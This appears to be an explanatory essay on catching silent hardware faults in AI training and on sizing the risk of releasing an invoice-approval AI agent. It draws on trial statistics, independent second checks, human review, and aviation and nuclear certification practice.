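Real faulty machines are a stricter test than flipped bits. As Khosla notes, Ma and colleagues tried a 32-bit checksum on their fifteen faulty machines, and it failed to flag the corruption on fourteen of them. They explain that the errors were small enough to pass for rounding. Altenbernd and Wiesner think the result suggests that the faults lay outside the matrix units. A finer tolerance would help if the errors were too small, but no matrix checksum would find faults outside those units. Until someone settles this, the checksum is best used as a first filter, as Khosla recommends.

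### Replaying steps and scanning the fleet

Operators can also repeat some of the work on another machine. Meta describes a design in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps. If the results differ, training pauses, then resumes with replacements for the machines involved while engineers investigate only those machines. If the spare machines repeat one step in 100, a fault that corrupts a single step has a 99% chance of going undetected, while one that corrupts 300 steps has a 5% chance. Any such comparison requires sound machines to round numbers identically.

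Scanning tests machines for faults instead of checking their results. Meta's Fleetscanner runs tests during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A chip that goes bad at a random time between two scans stays in use for three to four weeks on average before the next one. A second tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside ordinary work and covers the fleet in days. But both tools can miss chips that fail only with particular data or at a particular temperature, voltage or clock frequency.

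Meta's third tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for cores on which ordinary programs raise unusually many exceptions. It runs no tests, but Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41%. A core that produced only plausible wrong numbers might never raise an exception, so Hardware Sentinel complements the other two tools but can't replace them.

Altenbernd and Wiesner's detector runs during training. At every step it measures how much the size of the weight update has changed since the previous step, and compares this with the average change early in training. The limit for flagging a change is lower when the gradient has grown more. With their chosen setting, the detector flags a change of 20 times the average if the gradient's size grows by 1, and a change of twice the average if it grows by 100. When a change is flagged, the program recomputes the step.

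In their experiments, the method brought the loss back to the level of fault-free runs and added only about 1% to the training time. However, they switched the fault off during each recomputation, so they did not test the method on faults that recur.

| Check | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix checksum | About 9% to 12% of multiplication time | Small errors, wrong inputs, every other operation |
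| Replay on another machine | One repeat of each chosen step | Steps that nobody repeats, errors that both machines share |
| Fleetscanner and Ripple | Test time on every machine | Faults that need particular data or conditions, or that begin after the test |
| Hardware Sentinel | Analysis only | Faults that raise no exceptions, design defects in every chip |
| Update detector | About 1% of training time | Small corruption, permanent faults, errors after training |

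A model that has learned something wrong will pass all five checks.

### Four questions before release

Someone therefore has to decide how much harm the remaining wrong answers may do. Four questions cover most of that decision:

- What does a wrong answer cost, and can anyone undo it?
- How many answers does the system give each day?
- How likely is someone to notice a wrong one?
- How quickly can the company stop using the system?

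Suppose a company pays 20,000 invoices a day and wants an AI agent to approve them. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Tests on old invoices suggest that the agent wrongly approves one in 10,000, and the company's accounting checks catch 70% of wrong payments in time to stop or recover them. The expected number of undetected errors is

20,000 × 1/10,000 × 30% = 0.6 a day

If auditors look for patterns once a quarter, about 54 wrong payments will have gone through before they can see a pattern, compared with about four if they look weekly. Switching the agent off may take a minute in either case, so the time it takes to notice a problem matters much more than the time it takes to act. Lean's developers, for example, pushed a fix for the kernel error one hour after the report, according to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. But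 the fix didn't affect proofs that the faulty version had already accepted.

Withdrawing the agent also requires people who can take over its work. A company that has dismissed everyone who used to approve payments can't withdraw the agent quickly, even if its software allows it.

### What a trial release can limit

Before the full release, the company lets the agent approve 1% of payments for 30 days, and its staff recheck every one. Suppose they find no wrong approvals. If the company makes N payments a day, the trial covers 0.3N of them, and by the rule of three the error rate could still be as high as 3/(0.3N). At full volume that rate would produce

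N × 3/(0.3N) = 10 wrong approvals a day

N cancels out, so the answer is the same for a company that pays 20,000 invoices and one that pays 2 million. The larger company learns more from its trial but also has more payments at risk. Here the limit is ten wrong approvals a day, five times what the earlier tests predicted, so the trial can't confirm that prediction. To reduce the limit to one a day, the company would have to extend the trial to 300 days or let the agent approve 10% of payments.

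The same calculation applies to each type of payment separately, which makes the trial look much less reassuring:

| Type of payment | Number a day | Number in the trial | Average loss from a wrong one | Loss a day at 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000, to a known account | 17,000 | 5,100 | $200 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 to $50,000, to a known account | 2,900 | 870 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| Over $50,000, or to a new account | 100 | 30 | $200,000 | $2 million |

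In the last row, 30 large payments without an error are too few to rule out the agent getting a tenth of large payments wrong in general, though nobody expects it to.

A trial also can't bound the rate of errors that arise only under other conditions, as Claude's top-k error did. Invoices at the end of the tax year may look different from those in the trial month. Fraudsters who had little reason to study the agent when it approved one payment in a hundred will study it once it approves nearly all of them.

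### When to add a person or a second system

In this example, the company could release the agent for small payments. Even the pessimistic figure is $2,000 a day, and checking a sample each week would show whether the errors are increasing.

The middle group needs a second check of a different kind. An ordinary program can compare the amount with the purchase order, compare the account number with a list of approved ones, and refuse any invoice that the company has already paid. These rules are precise enough to prove that the program follows them. The rule against paying twice needs particular care, because IronFleet's specification omitted a similar requirement, and double payments often happen when a computer resends a payment request after a network failure. If the program stops 95% of wrong approvals, the possible loss falls from $80,000 a day to $4,000.

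Using another language model as the second check would be riskier, because an invoice that misleads one model may mislead the other. Separately built systems vary in how often they fail together. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs, but researchers who tested C compilers in 2011 never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. They suspected that compilers differ more internally than the programs in that experiment did. A company can measure how much two models' failures overlap by giving both a set of invoices with known errors and counting how many get past both.

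People should approve the large payments. Reviewing 100 payments a day at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, which is work for two or three people. Reviewing all 20,000 would take more than 400 people, and the company would then hardly need the agent.

Human reviewers also miss errors. If the agent wrongly approves one large payment in 10,000, the reviewers will see a wrong one about every 100 days, and they may get used to agreeing. The company can measure how often they miss errors by planting false invoices. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, they probably catch around 90% of real errors of the same kind. Reviewers should also decide before they see the agent's answer, so that it can't influence them.

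The company can also change the answers to the four questions. If it holds every payment to a new account for two days and tells the supplier at once through a known contact, somebody can stop a wrong payment that would otherwise be irreversible. This may reduce the risk more than a better model would, and it costs very little.

### How aviation and nuclear power use formal evidence

Aviation regulators also base their limits on the consequence of a failure. For large aircraft, the limit of about one in a billion flight hours applies only to catastrophic failures. The limit is about one in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 hours for a major one, which makes the crew's work much harder. Regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

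If the payment company wanted no more than one wrong large payment in ten years, the agent could make at most one error in 365,000 large payments. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 1.1 million large payments without an error, or 30 years of business. The company can't collect that evidence, so it has to follow aviation's other rule and never let a large payment depend on the agent alone.

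Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, sorts programs into five levels by the consequence of a failure and requires more evidence at the higher levels. It does not use failure rates for software. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proof to replace some reviews and tests. Developers must justify the method and every assumption behind the proof, and must still test the finished program on the real computer. These conditions fit the evidence from CompCert and the distributed systems well, since nearly all the bugs there came from wrong assumptions or unproved connections.

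Nuclear power has similar rules. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome produces software that can shut down a reactor. Engineers draw a diagram of standard blocks joined by signals, and a program translates it into C. A second program then checks that the C code contains every block and connection in the diagram and no others, and that each block runs before the blocks that use its result. CompCert compiles the code only if this check succeeds.

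The checking program must not share source code with the translator, because a mistake in the shared code could cause the translator to produce an error and the checker to miss it. The checker's job is also simpler, since the translator has to choose one of many valid orders for the blocks, while the checker only has to confirm that the chosen order breaks no rule.

Berard and Kreckel worked on the part of CompCert where Monniaux and Boulmé had found most of the bugs. CompCert used unproved code to expand instructions that copy blocks of memory. The new version does most of that expansion in proved code, and the routines that read the reactor's signals run 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet adopted it. Berard and Kreckel do not expect proof to replace tests of the complete system. They think proof is most useful when engineers later change a small part of a diagram and need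 confidence that the tools have not introduced an error.

Both industries require a written specification before anyone proves or tests anything. The payment company could follow their rules for the program that checks account numbers, but not for the language model that reads the invoices.

### Telling users about a rare defect

Suppose the agent's maker discovers, a year after release, that the agent overlooks one kind of altered account number in one payment in 10 million. A customer with 20,000 payments a day would lose money this way about once in 500 days. Across 10,000 customers of that size, there would be about 20 such losses a day. The maker could truthfully describe the defect as negligible for any one customer while knowing it causes thousands of wrong payments a year.

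The best argument for keeping quiet is that criminals who learned which alteration works could use it in every invoice. For a hosted agent, this justifies a short delay while the maker corrects the software, but customers then need to be told so that they can look for wrong payments they have already made. The argument is weak when the maker has no correction, since criminals may find the alteration themselves while customers who know nothing take no precautions.

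Makers also fear that customers will overreact to news of a bug. Intel might have argued this in 1994, but it lost credibility by staying silent. A more practical objection is that complex products have thousands of known bugs, and customers notified of every one will soon stop reading the notices. A maker can publish a searchable list of all known bugs and write directly only to customers whose use could trigger a serious one.

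Lean's notice about its kernel is a good model. It states what could go wrong, who discovered the error and which version fixes it. It also warns that the other checker is not a complete defence, and advises people who handle possibly malicious proofs to update that checker too. Readers can tell from this whether the error matters to them.

Whether a defect matters often depends on facts that a system's developers do not have. When Fonseca and colleagues reported that IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests, its developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include carrying out each request only once, and they added a comment to the source code saying so. The omission is harmless in a program that only looks up data but could be expensive in one that makes payments, and only the user could know what a repeated request would do.

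It therefore makes sense for the maker to publish the trigger, the effect and the affected versions, and for users to judge whether the defect matters to them. This works less well for a small business with nobody able to judge this. It doesn't work at all for people who bear the loss without having chosen the product, such as a supplier whose money goes to a thief. Road users are in the same position with robotaxis, but the law does not leave that decision to the maker and its customers. Waymo had to report its software faults to the regulator.
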